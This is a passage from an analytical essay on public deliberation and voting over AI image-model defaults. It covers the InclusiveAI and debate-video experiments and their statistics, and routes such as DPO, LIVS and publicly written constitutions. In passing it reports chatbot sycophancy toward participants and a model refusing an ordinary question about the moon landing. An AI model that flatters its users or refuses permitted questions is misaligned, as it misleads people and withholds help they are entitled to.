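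Sharma and colleagues tested whether the four shares, taken together, differed between people who used quadratic voting and people who used weighted ranking. The shares differed in round 1 (p = 0.022). If the voting rule made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. There was no good evidence of a difference in round 2 (p = 0.37). The distribution of tokens had no significant effect in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40).

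Most of the difference in round 1 came from one option, user information, which received 11 percentage points less from people who used quadratic voting. Only about half of those points went to other options, and the rest are among the missing tokens. It isn't obvious why quadratic voting would reduce support for this option in particular.

The effect in round 1 lost significance (p = 0.107) when the researchers added an interaction, which allows the effect of the voting rule to differ between equal and unequal tokens. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because the expanded analysis tests the voting rule only among the 49 people with the 20/80 distribution, which the researchers coded as 0 and equal tokens as 1. A test on half as many people will often miss a real effect. The interaction had a p-value of 0.93, so there was no sign that the effect depended on how tokens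 were distributed. Round 2 did not reproduce the result, which is a stronger reason to doubt it.

The same coding explains another claim. Sharma and colleagues say that the distribution of tokens "significantly affects" the outcome in round 2, citing a p-value of 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test covers only the 36 people who used weighted ranking. Among them, flags received 41% with equal tokens but 22% with the 20/80 distribution. A larger study might confirm this big gap, but groups of 18 can differ this much by chance.

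### How people rated the process

Most of the study's conclusions are about participants' opinions of the vote, which were favourable. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 6.23 for whether the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.80 for whether they trusted the process to decide what counts as bias in a way that reflects public consensus.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages, and accepted only users of generative AI. These participants may be easier to please than the general public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the teams OpenAI funded found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave.

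People who used quadratic voting rated their method 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale than people who used weighted ranking (p = 0.037). But they gave lower scores for participatory democracy (by 0.22 points, p = 0.044) and civil liberties (by 0.20 points, p = 0.022). Each participant used only one method, so nobody compared the two directly. Sharma and colleagues emphasize the fairness result when they recommend quadratic voting with equal tokens, but the evidence for the drawbacks is about as strong.

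None of these results is very reliable, because the researchers tested so many. Their earlier report lists 23 measures of how participants perceived the process. If the voting rule affected none of them and the measures were independent, there would be a 69% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for 23 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.002, and no difference between the two voting rules has a p-value that low.

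Some effects of equal tokens do pass. People with equal tokens were much less likely to think that the distribution of voting power could produce unexpected outcomes, by almost one point on the five-point scale. They also rated the process 0.28 points higher on electoral democracy (p = 0.001). People's preference for equal voting power is unsurprising, but it is the best-supported finding in the study.

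The measures of democracy come from V-Dem, a research project that assesses how democratic countries are, and don't transfer easily to a vote on an image model. The survey for the video experiment, printed in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, has nearly all the same headings, and two of its questions have no obvious connection to a rule for counting votes on DALL·E. One, under "political equality", is whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens. The other, under "liberal democracy", is whether AI models will operate without interference from the development team.

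Sharma and colleagues may have reported one result in the wrong direction. They say that people who used quadratic voting thought the process was better at maintaining order, but the coefficient they give is negative (−0.33). A negative coefficient would fit their claim if the survey question had been whether the process was bad at maintaining order, but according to the earlier report, the question was whether it was good at it.

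OpenAI summarised the project as finding that people see methods as more democratic and fair when they let people express how strongly they feel and give everyone an equal say. The experiment supports the claim about an equal say, but it can't support the one about strength of feeling, because both rules let people divide tokens according to how much they cared. No group used one person, one vote. The researchers explain that adding methods such as single-choice voting would have required many more participants. At the average size of the existing groups, a fifth group with one vote each would have needed about 44 people.

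Sharma and colleagues also suggest that deciding through a DAO can satisfy people more than leaving the decision to a few companies. This is a guess, because the study did not have participants experience a decision made by a few companies.

People who trusted AI to treat them fairly were more likely to find the voting method relevant, with a correlation of 0.33. The researchers calculated 414 such correlations, of which about 20 would look significant by chance, but this one is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Moats and Ganguly warn that people who distrust AI may not want to take part in a discussion guided by a chatbot, and suggest that such groups might need a human moderator.

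### What participants said about stereotypes

Neither group objected to stereotypes outright. The American who cited the 86% figure and the participant who saw almost no male nurses at home both thought a female nurse was reasonable. One participant from the Global South said, "Avoiding stereotypes is not always a good thing," and argued that users could always ask for a different picture. Only a few people put representation ahead of statistical accuracy.

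The groups differed on compromise. Some participants from the Global South wanted "some sort of middle ground", with enough variety to show other perspectives but not so much as to puzzle users. Participants in the United States tended to want the model to be either accurate or open about its inaccuracies, and one explicitly rejected a middle ground.

In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues describe this as Americans being less tolerant of pictures of female nurses, but the comments they quote don't show that. The Americans were less tolerant of inaccuracy, and the one who discussed nurses defended the female nurse as accurate.

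The two groups also differ in more than nationality, because all the Americans were blind. The researchers treat the comment about how close together the nurse and the CEO stood as reflecting a social norm that was absent among the Americans. But someone who can't see the picture will not notice the distance unless a description mentions it. Sighted Americans might have found the pose just as odd.

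The quotations need some caution because one of them differs between the 2026 paper and the earlier report. In the 2026 paper, the participant who defends stereotypes also says that almost 100% of nurses are women. That sentence is missing from the same comment in the earlier report, where the comment may have been shortened. Another participant's remark that all the nurses in their country are women appears in both.

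Many participants wanted more control than a single picture gives them. They asked for several pictures to choose from, ways to change part of a picture, and an explanation of why the model had drawn it that way. Some also worried that a model that adapted too closely to a user's profile would narrow that person's exposure to other cultures or misuse personal data. These worries apply to tracking preferences, which led in round 1. The participants who worried may have voted for it anyway or for something else, but the published averages don't show which.

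People made more scattered comments to the chatbot than to each other in the forum, where they gave more considered answers and disagreed more. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. If so, a chatbot is a poor substitute for a human discussion partner, at least when the purpose is to test people's views.

It is less clear whether the discussion changed any votes. In exit interviews, participants said hearing other views helped them find compromises or make informed choices, but many also said they ultimately voted according to their own preferences. Every group had access to the forum before voting, so the researchers had no comparison group for measuring its effect.

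### The question missing from the ballot

A developer who wanted to implement the result still wouldn't know how many male nurses to show, because no option mentioned nurses, CEOs, men or women. The three options for change all concern how the model should find out what a user wants, and none covers what it should do when it can't. A new user has no recorded preferences to track, and many people will type "a nurse" without adding a flag.

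The ballot also split support between two similar options, using information about users and tracking their preferences. Under both, the model adapts to the person without a specific instruction. In round 2, the two options together received 49% to 66% of the tokens in each group, compared with 22% to 41% for flags. A single option for automatic adaptation might not have received all of those tokens, because some supporters of one option might have disliked the other, but it might well have beaten flags in all four groups.

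Sharma and colleagues write that participants "converged on key LLM design improvements". That is a generous description. Participants agreed that the model should change but not on how, and the leading option received about a third of the tokens in both rounds.

The researchers ended the experiment with the vote and did not change a model. Participants had given an average rating of 6.14 out of 7 when asked whether their contributions would be used appropriately to design one. Some were more doubtful, including a blind participant who expected developers to be swayed by commercial needs, deadlines or the belief that disabled people's needs were too much work.

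### How many people took part, and where they lived

The published accounts disagree about the number of participants. The 2026 paper gives 177, which is the sum of the groups in the table. The earlier report gives 183, with 81 people instead of 75 in the blind group. The University of Illinois project page *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* gives 235, as does the abstract of a December 2023 talk on the work of Sharma and colleagues. Adding the 56 people from the pilot would bring the total to 233 or 239, neither of which matches 235.

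Some of the percentages don't fit 177 people either. The paper reports that 60.33% of participants were men, which matches 111 out of 184 but no whole number out of 177. The satisfaction ratings match a total of 138 people, so perhaps a fifth of the participants didn't answer those questions. The average ratings are identical in the earlier report and the 2026 paper, although the stated number of participants fell from 183 to 177.

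The paper's introduction calls the participants "US internet users", but most of them took part in the Global South round. Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* describes them more accurately as people from around the world. None of these discrepancies would reverse a finding by itself, but they make it hard to check results that depend on small differences between groups of about 20 people.

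The researchers also say that their groups reflected the demographic proportions of blind people and people from the Global South. That seems unlikely. About 60% of the participants were men, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree and just over half used AI tools almost every day.

### The researchers' own doubts, and a button for objections

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The forum relied on fixed instructions and suggested topics, and they think an impartial AI facilitator could help people understand each other better. Given the doubts about AI moderation, a facilitator might also drive away some of the people the process most needs to hear from. Sharma and colleagues also worry that malicious participants could mislead a discussion, but note that automatic filters might remove legitimate comments too.

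They also concede that participants could not write their own proposals. In future, they would let users, policymakers and regulators draft proposals, and would consult the community before a formal vote. This would help with the missing question, since someone could then propose a specific share of male nurses. The researchers add that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their numbers warrant, and that another panel might reach a different decision. They plan to test how the results vary with who is on the panel.

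Their most practical proposal is a button labelled "Challenge this Response". A user who thought a picture was biased, unclear or harmful could press it to open a discussion, suggest an alternative and vote on improvements. The system would flag disputed outputs for developers and build up a record of users' preferences. In the paper on the video experiment, the researchers describe the button as a plugin for ChatGPT that could also handle medical explanations and summaries of debates.

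The button would let users choose the topic, which participants in the experiments could not do. Users could have raised the complaint about the nurse standing too close to the CEO, for example, without anyone having to anticipate it. The button is less suited to complaints about defaults, because a user who sees only a few pictures can't tell whether the model is exaggerating. The discussions would also attract people who were already annoyed, and organized groups could flood them.

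Nobody has tested the button yet. The researchers intend to compare their process with moderation by a company, voting without discussion, and audits by experts. Those comparisons would show whether the process improves on what companies do now.

### Journalists and the public watch a debate

The second experiment used a model that interprets video instead of making pictures. For *Aligning AI with Public Values*, published in conference proceedings in October 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT the frames, sound and captions from a six-minute clip of a 2020 US presidential debate and asked it to describe what happened.

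They first interviewed ten Americans who worked in or studied journalism and media. These experts found ChatGPT's summary factually accurate but flat. It left out the speakers' tone, the personal attacks and the conflict, and gave too little background to be useful as news. The experts also wanted better storytelling. One said he wouldn't normally use ChatGPT to analyse a single video, but might use it on a hundred to count interruptions and look for patterns.

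The researchers then recruited 114 US residents through an online panel and paid each $30. As in the earlier experiment, participants talked to a chatbot, discussed the topic with others and voted under one of four combinations of voting rule and token distribution. The options on the ballot were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

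A pilot with 20 people had improved this ballot considerably. The researchers took the original options from academic literature, including "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". After the pilot, they replaced these with options that described what viewers would get, such as more facts, which people can have an opinion on without ever having built a model.

The average shares were as follows:

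| Group | People | Current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted ranking, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted ranking, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

The researchers conclude that the experts emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public wanted factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality. The vote supports the conclusion that the public wanted facts, but the claim about neutrality is harder to accept because analysing emotions came second in all four groups. In the discussions, one participant complained that the summary had left out the "heated argument" between the speakers, a criticism much like the experts'.

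The experts also cared about facts, and described checking several sources as part of their normal work. They never voted on the four options, so we can't compare their priorities directly with the public's. The clearest difference may be that the experts judged the summary as a piece of journalism, while several members of the public wanted a tool to help them follow the debate. One suggested marking false statements in red and true ones in green, and another wanted the two candidates' descriptions side by side.

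"More specific facts" is also broad enough that people with different aims can support it. One participant wished the model would acknowledge that Donald Trump had not been a good steward of the discussion. Viewers would disagree about whether that is a fact about his behaviour or political bias. The developer can't learn from the vote which facts to include, and in a debate between two candidates, people would disagree mostly about that.

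### What the voting rules changed this time

Facts came first and emotions second in every group, regardless of the voting rule. The researchers describe this as a stable preference, yet their abstract says that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The tests they report for the voting rules concern participants' perceptions, not how the tokens were divided.

They also argue that early adopters with more tokens influenced the result, because the gap between emotions and user feedback was smaller in the 20/80 groups, by about 2 points under quadratic voting and 5 points under weighted ranking. But these figures average each person's shares, counting someone with many tokens no more than anyone else, so the extra voting power can't explain the smaller gap. With fewer than 30 people in most groups, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

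Participants did feel differently about the rules. On a five-point scale, worry about unexpected outcomes was 0.48 points lower among those who used quadratic voting and 0.40 points lower among those with equal tokens. Equal tokens reduced this worry by 1.15 points more under quadratic voting than under weighted ranking (p = 0.002). InclusiveAI also found that people with equal tokens expected fewer surprises, so the equal-token result has some support from two separate groups of participants.

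Other findings from InclusiveAI were not repeated in the video experiment. According to the video experiment's abstract, quadratic voting strengthened the sense of liberal democracy and political equality. In InclusiveAI, people who used quadratic voting had given lower scores for liberal democracy. According to the video experiment's analysis, the increase in political equality came from equal tokens, which raised the score by 0.81 points, and not from quadratic voting. Participants rated the overall process lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens (3.89 out of 5), the combination that had looked best in InclusiveAI, and highest with quadratic voting and a 20/80 token distribution (4.17).

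The researchers also compared Republicans with Democrats. Republicans seemed less interested in more specific facts (p = 0.084) and more interested in user feedback (p = 0.054). Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only about 25 of the participants were Republicans. The discussion section nevertheless presents both as findings about how party affiliation shapes people's views of AI. A developer who relied on them might build different video summaries for Republicans and Democrats based on a few people's votes.

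## Turning a public decision into a changed model

The two leading options in the InclusiveAI vote wouldn't have required a developer to train the model again. A company could store what each user likes, or offer tags for requests, and add that information to the prompt. Many decisions about how pictures should look require more than that. A developer has five main ways to carry out a public decision:

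| Route | Decisions it suits | Main limit | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | What share of pictures show a given kind of person | The image model must already be able to draw what the prompt adds | Count the people in several hundred pictures |
| Changing filters | Bans | A filter removes pictures but can't improve them | Submit requests from both sides of the line |
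| Adding training data | How a body, object or custom should look | Someone has to collect the pictures, with consent | Ask people who know the subject to rate new pictures |
| Fine-tuning on preference pairs | Qualities that people recognize but can't easily describe | A pair records which picture won, but not why | Have new people compare the old and new models |
| Training on written principles | General rules that cover many situations | Another model interprets the rules | Test pictures against each principle |

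Outsiders usually can't tell from the pictures which route a company took, but they can test whether the pictures match the decision.

### Instructions and filters

Rewriting prompts is the quickest way to carry out a public decision, and the best way to control how often each group appears. If the public decides that 14 in 100 nurses should be men when the prompt doesn't specify gender, the company's software can randomly add "male" to 14% of those prompts and "female" to the rest. For "a nurse helping a CEO", it can randomly choose one of the four gender pairings, using shares that voters chose. The software needs exceptions for prompts where the context already determines who should be shown, which Google's Gemini team failed to provide. Rewriting also affects only requests that pass through the company's software, so anyone who can run the image model directly still gets the old default.

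This is also the easiest route to check. If the company has done what it promised, an auditor who generates 400 pictures of nurses will find about 42 to 70 men in 95% of such tests. A model that still showed 2% men would produce about 8. The auditor has to repeat the test regularly, because the company can change an instruction in minutes.

A community could also write the instructions itself. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a public repository where people maintain prompts together and keep a record of every version. In a pilot with language models, answers to contested policy questions were neutral 24% of the time with a single author's prompt and 48% to 52% of the time with prompts from the repository. That result wouldn't carry over to pictures of nurses, because a picture has to show a particular person. In a simulated log of incidents, giving the community a veto cut the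 average time to fix a harmful output from about 30 hours to 6, though a simulation can't show how fast real volunteers would act.

Filters suit prohibitions, such as a ban on undressing people in photographs, but are a poor way to set a default. If a model shows 98 women and 2 men, a filter would have to discard 96 of every 100 pictures to get an even split. An auditor who tests a ban should report how many permitted requests the filter blocked and how many forbidden ones it allowed. In many countries, most auditors couldn't lawfully test for sexual images of children, so the company or testers with legal permission would have to run those tests.

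### How fine-tuning on preference pairs works

People can often say which of two parks looks more welcoming without being able to write an instruction for making one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns such choices into training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict people's choices and then trained the main model to score well by those predictions. DPO needs only the preference pairs. Training adjusts the model to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

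L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y₁ is the output that people preferred, and y₂ is the one they rejected.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training produces output y for that prompt. π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, so a ratio of 1 means that training has changed nothing.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the original.
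- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, in this case the probability that the formula assigns to the choice people actually made.
- E is the average over all pairs. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss large when that probability is small.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred output 20% more likely and the rejected one 20% less likely. With β = 1, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. With β = 5, the same change gives a probability of 0.88, so further change would reduce the loss only slightly. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each training step. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin a language model's output.

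The formula comes from an assumption about how people choose, called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a hidden score r, and the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂). The aim is to raise the average score while paying a penalty, set by β, for moving away from the original model. The best model for this aim is:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Both outputs in a pair share the same Z, so it cancels out of r₁ − r₂, leaving the expression inside σ in the loss.

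This formula is awkward for a vote on defaults because an evenly divided public leaves the company's default unchanged. Suppose a model shows a man in 2 of 100 pictures of nurses, and people who compare a male nurse with a female one choose the man half the time. The two kinds of picture then have equal scores, so the best model by this formula still shows 2 men in 100.

If 60% of people choose the man, the odds of a male nurse are multiplied by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. A 2% share of men then rises to 3% with β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2, and 54% with β = 0.1. The public gives the same answers in all three cases, so the difference comes from the engineer's choice of β. In practice, engineers also decide when to stop training, usually before the model reaches these shares. Preference pairs are therefore a bad way to carry out a decision about shares.

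### What changes for image models

For a diffusion model, calculating the probability of a finished picture is impractical because the model makes it in so many steps. The image version of DPO uses errors in predicting noise instead. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out the method. Software adds noise to both pictures in a pair, and the model in training and the frozen original each try to predict that noise. For each picture, the software then calculates:

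d = ½‖ε̂ − ε‖² − ½‖ε̂₀ − ε‖²

Here ε is the real noise, ε̂ is the prediction of the model in training, and ε̂₀ is the original model's prediction. A negative d means that the model in training now predicts the noise better than the original does, which serves as a sign that it has become more likely to make such a picture. With d₁ for the preferred picture and d₂ for the rejected one, the loss becomes:

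L = −E[ log σ( −β(d₁ − d₂) ) ]

The loss depends only on the gap between d₁ and d₂. If the error rises by 1 unit for the preferred picture and by 3 for the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model has become worse at both. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap widened while both errors grew, and picture quality could deteriorate. They then weakened the push away from the rejected picture whenever it would harm the preferred one, which improved results on automated measures of quality and preference.

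A company could truthfully report that its model now separates the pictures people preferred from the ones they rejected, even if the pictures it generates have got worse. Outsiders therefore need to see what the model generates before and after training.

### Montréal's public spaces

Only one project seems to have held public discussions, used them to fine-tune an image model, and then had residents test the result. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes two years of work in Montréal on how Stable Diffusion XL depicts parks, streets and squares.

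The researchers contacted 100 community organizations and worked with 30, including disability groups, women's centres and a Congolese community centre. In six workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of images of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which yielded 634 concepts. Merging similar concepts left 35 criteria. The researchers then used 34 interviews and an 18-person workshop to reduce these to six: Accessibility, Safety, Comfort, Invitingness, Inclusivity and Diversity.

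Residents wrote 440 prompts, apparently at the WeDesign workshop, and GPT-4o wrote about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and software kept the four that differed most. Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of pictures on three of the six criteria, chosen at random for each pair, because people in a trial had found it hard to judge all six. For each criterion, the annotator moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. After cleaning, the dataset had 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 pictures.

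The researchers used 35,510 of the comparisons to fine-tune the model with DPO. This took 1,500 training steps on a single graphics processor, which was little work compared with two years of meetings. Residents then compared the tuned model's pictures with the original's. They preferred the tuned model in about 700 answers, preferred the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100.

The paper reports 2,200 test comparisons, but these figures add up to 2,100, the total in both Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), and *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026). Adding 2,200 to the 35,510 training comparisons gives exactly 37,710, the dataset's published size, so that size may include the test comparisons.

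When residents expressed a preference, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* gives a margin of error of about 3 points, but its calculation treats the answers as independent. The true margin is probably wider, because only 25 people attended the test workshop and they gave about 84 answers each on average. The result is still good evidence that fine-tuning moved the pictures in the direction these residents wanted. In two thirds of all comparisons, however, they either preferred the other model or expressed no preference.

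### What a neutral answer means

A neutral answer could mean that the two pictures looked much the same, that each was better in some way, that the criterion wasn't visible in either, or that both were bad. The annotation instructions told people to use the middle of the slider both when neither picture fitted a criterion and when both fitted it equally well. Klassert and colleagues avoided this problem on their website by offering "tie" and "both are bad" as separate answers.

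Some evidence suggests that people gave neutral answers partly because the pictures were similar. Prompts written by residents led to fewer neutral answers than prompts written by GPT-4o, and Mushkani and colleagues think the residents' prompts produced more varied pictures. Some participants also said in interviews that subtle or symbolic features were hard to see.

The thesis argues that cities should treat neutral answers as a sign that an issue needs discussion, rather than force them into a training target. This makes sense if residents are torn between two visions of a park. If they can't see a difference between the pictures, there is nothing to discuss, and the developer may need to train the model harder. The researchers could have separated these cases by asking for a reason, or by including some pairs in which both pictures came from the original model. Those pairs would show how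 often people answer neutrally when training has changed nothing.

Testers gave neutral answers most often for Inclusivity and Diversity. Mushkani and colleagues note that criteria with more training annotations, such as Comfort and Invitingness, improved more, and suggest that more data would help. But the difference could also come from how visible each quality is, since a bench is easier to see in an image than a sense of welcome. When a quality is easy to see, annotators will express more preferences about it and testers will notice more improvement. In that case, collecting more comparisons might do little for qualities that an image can't show.

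The instructions may have made Diversity especially hard to judge. The paper defines it partly as the "representation of different demographic groups", but annotators had to judge only the urban space and ignore the people in it. An annotator who followed this rule couldn't prefer a square for its more varied crowd. This conflict could explain part of the weak result, but the researchers don't discuss it.

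Two people who joined after the workshops rated the models about equally, while most of the others favoured the tuned model at least slightly. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that missing the earlier discussions may have affected how they saw the pictures. If so, the improvement might be visible mainly to people who had learned what to look for or who wanted the project to succeed, and not to other Montréal residents. But the two could easily have agreed by chance or had something else in common. Researchers could test this properly by recruiting residents new to the project, sending a random half to a workshop, and then asking everyone to compare the models.

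### How one criterion can lose every time

DPO needs a single winner for each pair of pictures, but annotators judged each pair on three criteria. The researchers settled conflicts by majority vote. If an annotator preferred the left picture for Safety and Comfort and the right one for Inclusivity, the training data recorded only "left".

Four such comparisons show what can happen:

| Pair | Safety | Comfort | Inclusivity | Recorded winner |
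|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| 2 | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| 4 | Left | Left | Right | Left |

The annotator expressed a clear view on Inclusivity four times, and each time the recorded winner was the less inclusive picture. Training on these pairs would make less inclusive pictures more likely, contrary to what the annotator wanted on that criterion, and someone who saw only the recorded winners could not detect the conflict.

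This happens when two criteria tend to go together, and some participants found it hard to separate Safety from Comfort. Choosing the criteria at random limited the problem, because only one of the ten possible sets of three that include Inclusivity also includes both Safety and Comfort. But if Invitingness usually agrees with those two as well, three of the ten sets combine Inclusivity with two criteria that usually agree with each other.

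The majority vote also discards how strongly people felt. Suppose the annotator moved the slider 0.1 towards the left picture for Safety and for Comfort, and the full 1.0 towards the right picture for Inclusivity. The right picture would win by 0.8 if the slider positions were added up, but the left picture wins the majority vote. This is the same choice as between counting voters and adding up their tokens, except that here the criteria are the voters.

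Some newer methods keep more of this information. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, mentions a form of DPO that handles several reward signals. *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Diffusion-KTO, which learns from likes and dislikes of single pictures, so it could use the answer "both are bad". With several signals, someone still has to decide how much weight to give Safety relative to Inclusivity. The public could vote on those weights, but the Montréal participants chose the criteria without setting weights for training.

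### Showing a model what it can't draw

The tuned model's images had clearer walkways and seating, but only sometimes included ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the model tuned only on Accessibility added more stairs when given a prompt for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms.

Preference pairs can't easily fix such errors. If neither picture contains a usable ramp, the annotator's choice gives the model no example of one. The developer needs pictures of real ramps and help from people who know what makes a ramp usable.

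*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers worked with three disability organizations to collect material of this kind. Two were in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature. The third represented people with dwarfism in the United States. Microsoft paid the organizations, and one project lead from each spent three days a week on the work for three months.

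The leads began by choosing about ten pictures that represented their community well and explaining why. They reduced these to a few themes, consulted other members, and aimed to collect 400 pictures. For each picture, they wrote why it was a good representation and marked as many as five important people, animals or objects. GPT-4o turned the explanations into prompts. For each community, three image models each made one picture from each of 100 prompts, and the leads rated the roughly 300 results from 1 to 5.

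Comments from the leads of disability organizations contain details that a general panel would probably miss. One AI picture showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stepping stool at a blackboard. The lead of the Kenyan short-stature organization rated it bad because the teacher looked like a child in uniform and someone could easily fall off the stool. Her members use folding stools with a second step. The lead of the organization for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of Braille devices to show hands using them.

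The communities also had to make their own value trade-offs. At a workshop in Nairobi, some urban members with vision impairments worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they recognized that omitting those pictures would exclude rural members. The project lead later met many farmers with vision impairments and added farming as a category. The American lead wanted some AI pictures to keep showing strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because that was true to her community's experience.

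The format of the collections influenced these decisions. The researchers proposed about five themes, each with four subthemes and around 20 pictures per subtheme, since an uneven collection could skew a model trained on it. But giving every subtheme the same number of pictures is also a choice about how to portray a community. Graduation needed fewer pictures than work, and the American lead had to represent about 400 types of dwarfism. The researchers relaxed the targets when leads couldn't find enough pictures, so the collection for people with vision impairments had only seven pictures on the digital economy.

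Thieme and colleagues did not retrain a model, so the study can't show that the collections lead to better pictures. They cite earlier research suggesting that small, high-quality datasets can help with fine-tuning. The ratings alone would provide little material for DPO. Three pictures for each of 100 prompts make at most 300 pairs per community, compared with more than 35,000 in Montréal. The researchers also removed clearly offensive pictures before the leads saw them, which spared the leads but left few examples of the worst failures in the ratings.

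The ratings may be more useful for checking pictures. The researchers hope to use them to train an automatic evaluator, which could test any company's pictures without access to the model. The evaluator would itself need testing, since existing automatic measures often give low scores to authentic depictions of assistive technology and high scores to wrong ones, such as a Braille display that looks like paper.

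### Training on principles that the public wrote

The last route has a precedent in language models. Huang and colleagues took the rules that 1,002 Americans had supported on Polis and trained a model on them with Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method's two phases. In the first, a model criticizes its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and revises them, and a new model trains on the revisions. In the second, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer better follows a randomly chosen principle. These judgments replace people's choices as the source of preference pairs.

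The random choice gives every principle the same weight, however popular it is. Huang and colleagues ranked the public's statements by support across two opinion groups and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, to make the result comparable with Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95. Statements that scored below 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1 had no influence on the model, while one just above that had as much influence as the most popular statement. The researchers mention that they could have weighted principles by support instead.

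The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the principles. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social bias, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

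The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model matched the opinions of every American political group 2 to 3 points less closely than Anthropic's did. The researchers think this is because the public's model declined to give opinions more often.

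Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. When they prompted it with the public's principles, its responses tended to agree with them, but a model that agrees with a principle may still break it. An outsider could write test cases for each principle and have people judge the answers, ideally people who had voted on the principles.

*C3AI* (2025) found that positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's preferences better than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". An organizer who rewrites the public's statements for training may therefore change their effect without changing their meaning. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) notes that principles can also be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model room to interpret them.

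### The nearest equivalents for images

No one seems to have trained an image model on principles that the public wrote, but developers already use a similar technique for other purposes. In *RubricRL* (2025), a language model reads each prompt and writes about ten criteria, such as the number of objects or their positions. It then marks each picture 1 or 0 on every criterion, and the average becomes the reward in training. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) derives its rules from pictures that people preferred, but the rules cover only visual quality and match to the prompt. *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) uses four rewards: match to the prompt, aesthetics, correct lettering and natural appearance. None of these systems has a criterion for whether a picture demeans the people in it.

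A developer could add criteria from a public process, such as "the ramp reaches the door" or "the stepping stool has a second step". These criteria suit the technique because a grader can check them in a single picture, provided it can recognize a safe stool.

Grading pictures one at a time doesn't work for a decision about proportions, such as showing 14 male nurses in every 100. If the criterion is "the nurse is a man", the model earns the highest reward by never showing a woman. If it is "the nurse can be a man or a woman", every picture passes, so the scores don't change the model. To train for the proportion, the grader would have to score whole sets of pictures.

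## One setting for everyone, or many

A developer who adjusts a model to show 14 men in every 100 pictures of nurses imposes that mix on every user, including people who voted for 50. The software could instead store a different number for each person. InclusiveAI's participants leaned towards this kind of solution, since their two leading options were tracking preferences and tagging requests. If each user could set their own mix, there might be no need to choose voters or count votes.

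There are three possible designs:

| Design | What people decide together | What they can decide separately | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared default | What the generator does when a prompt leaves something open | What to write in the prompt | People who lose the vote get the winners' default whenever they don't specify |
| Personal settings within shared limits | The limits, and the starting value for new users | Everything inside the limits | Other people see the pictures too |
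| Separate models that communities govern | Each community decides about its own model | Which model to use | Someone has to define the community and pay for the model |

Personal settings reduce the number of collective decisions but don't eliminate them. If most users never open the settings menu, most pictures will be made with the defaults.

### Learning one person's taste

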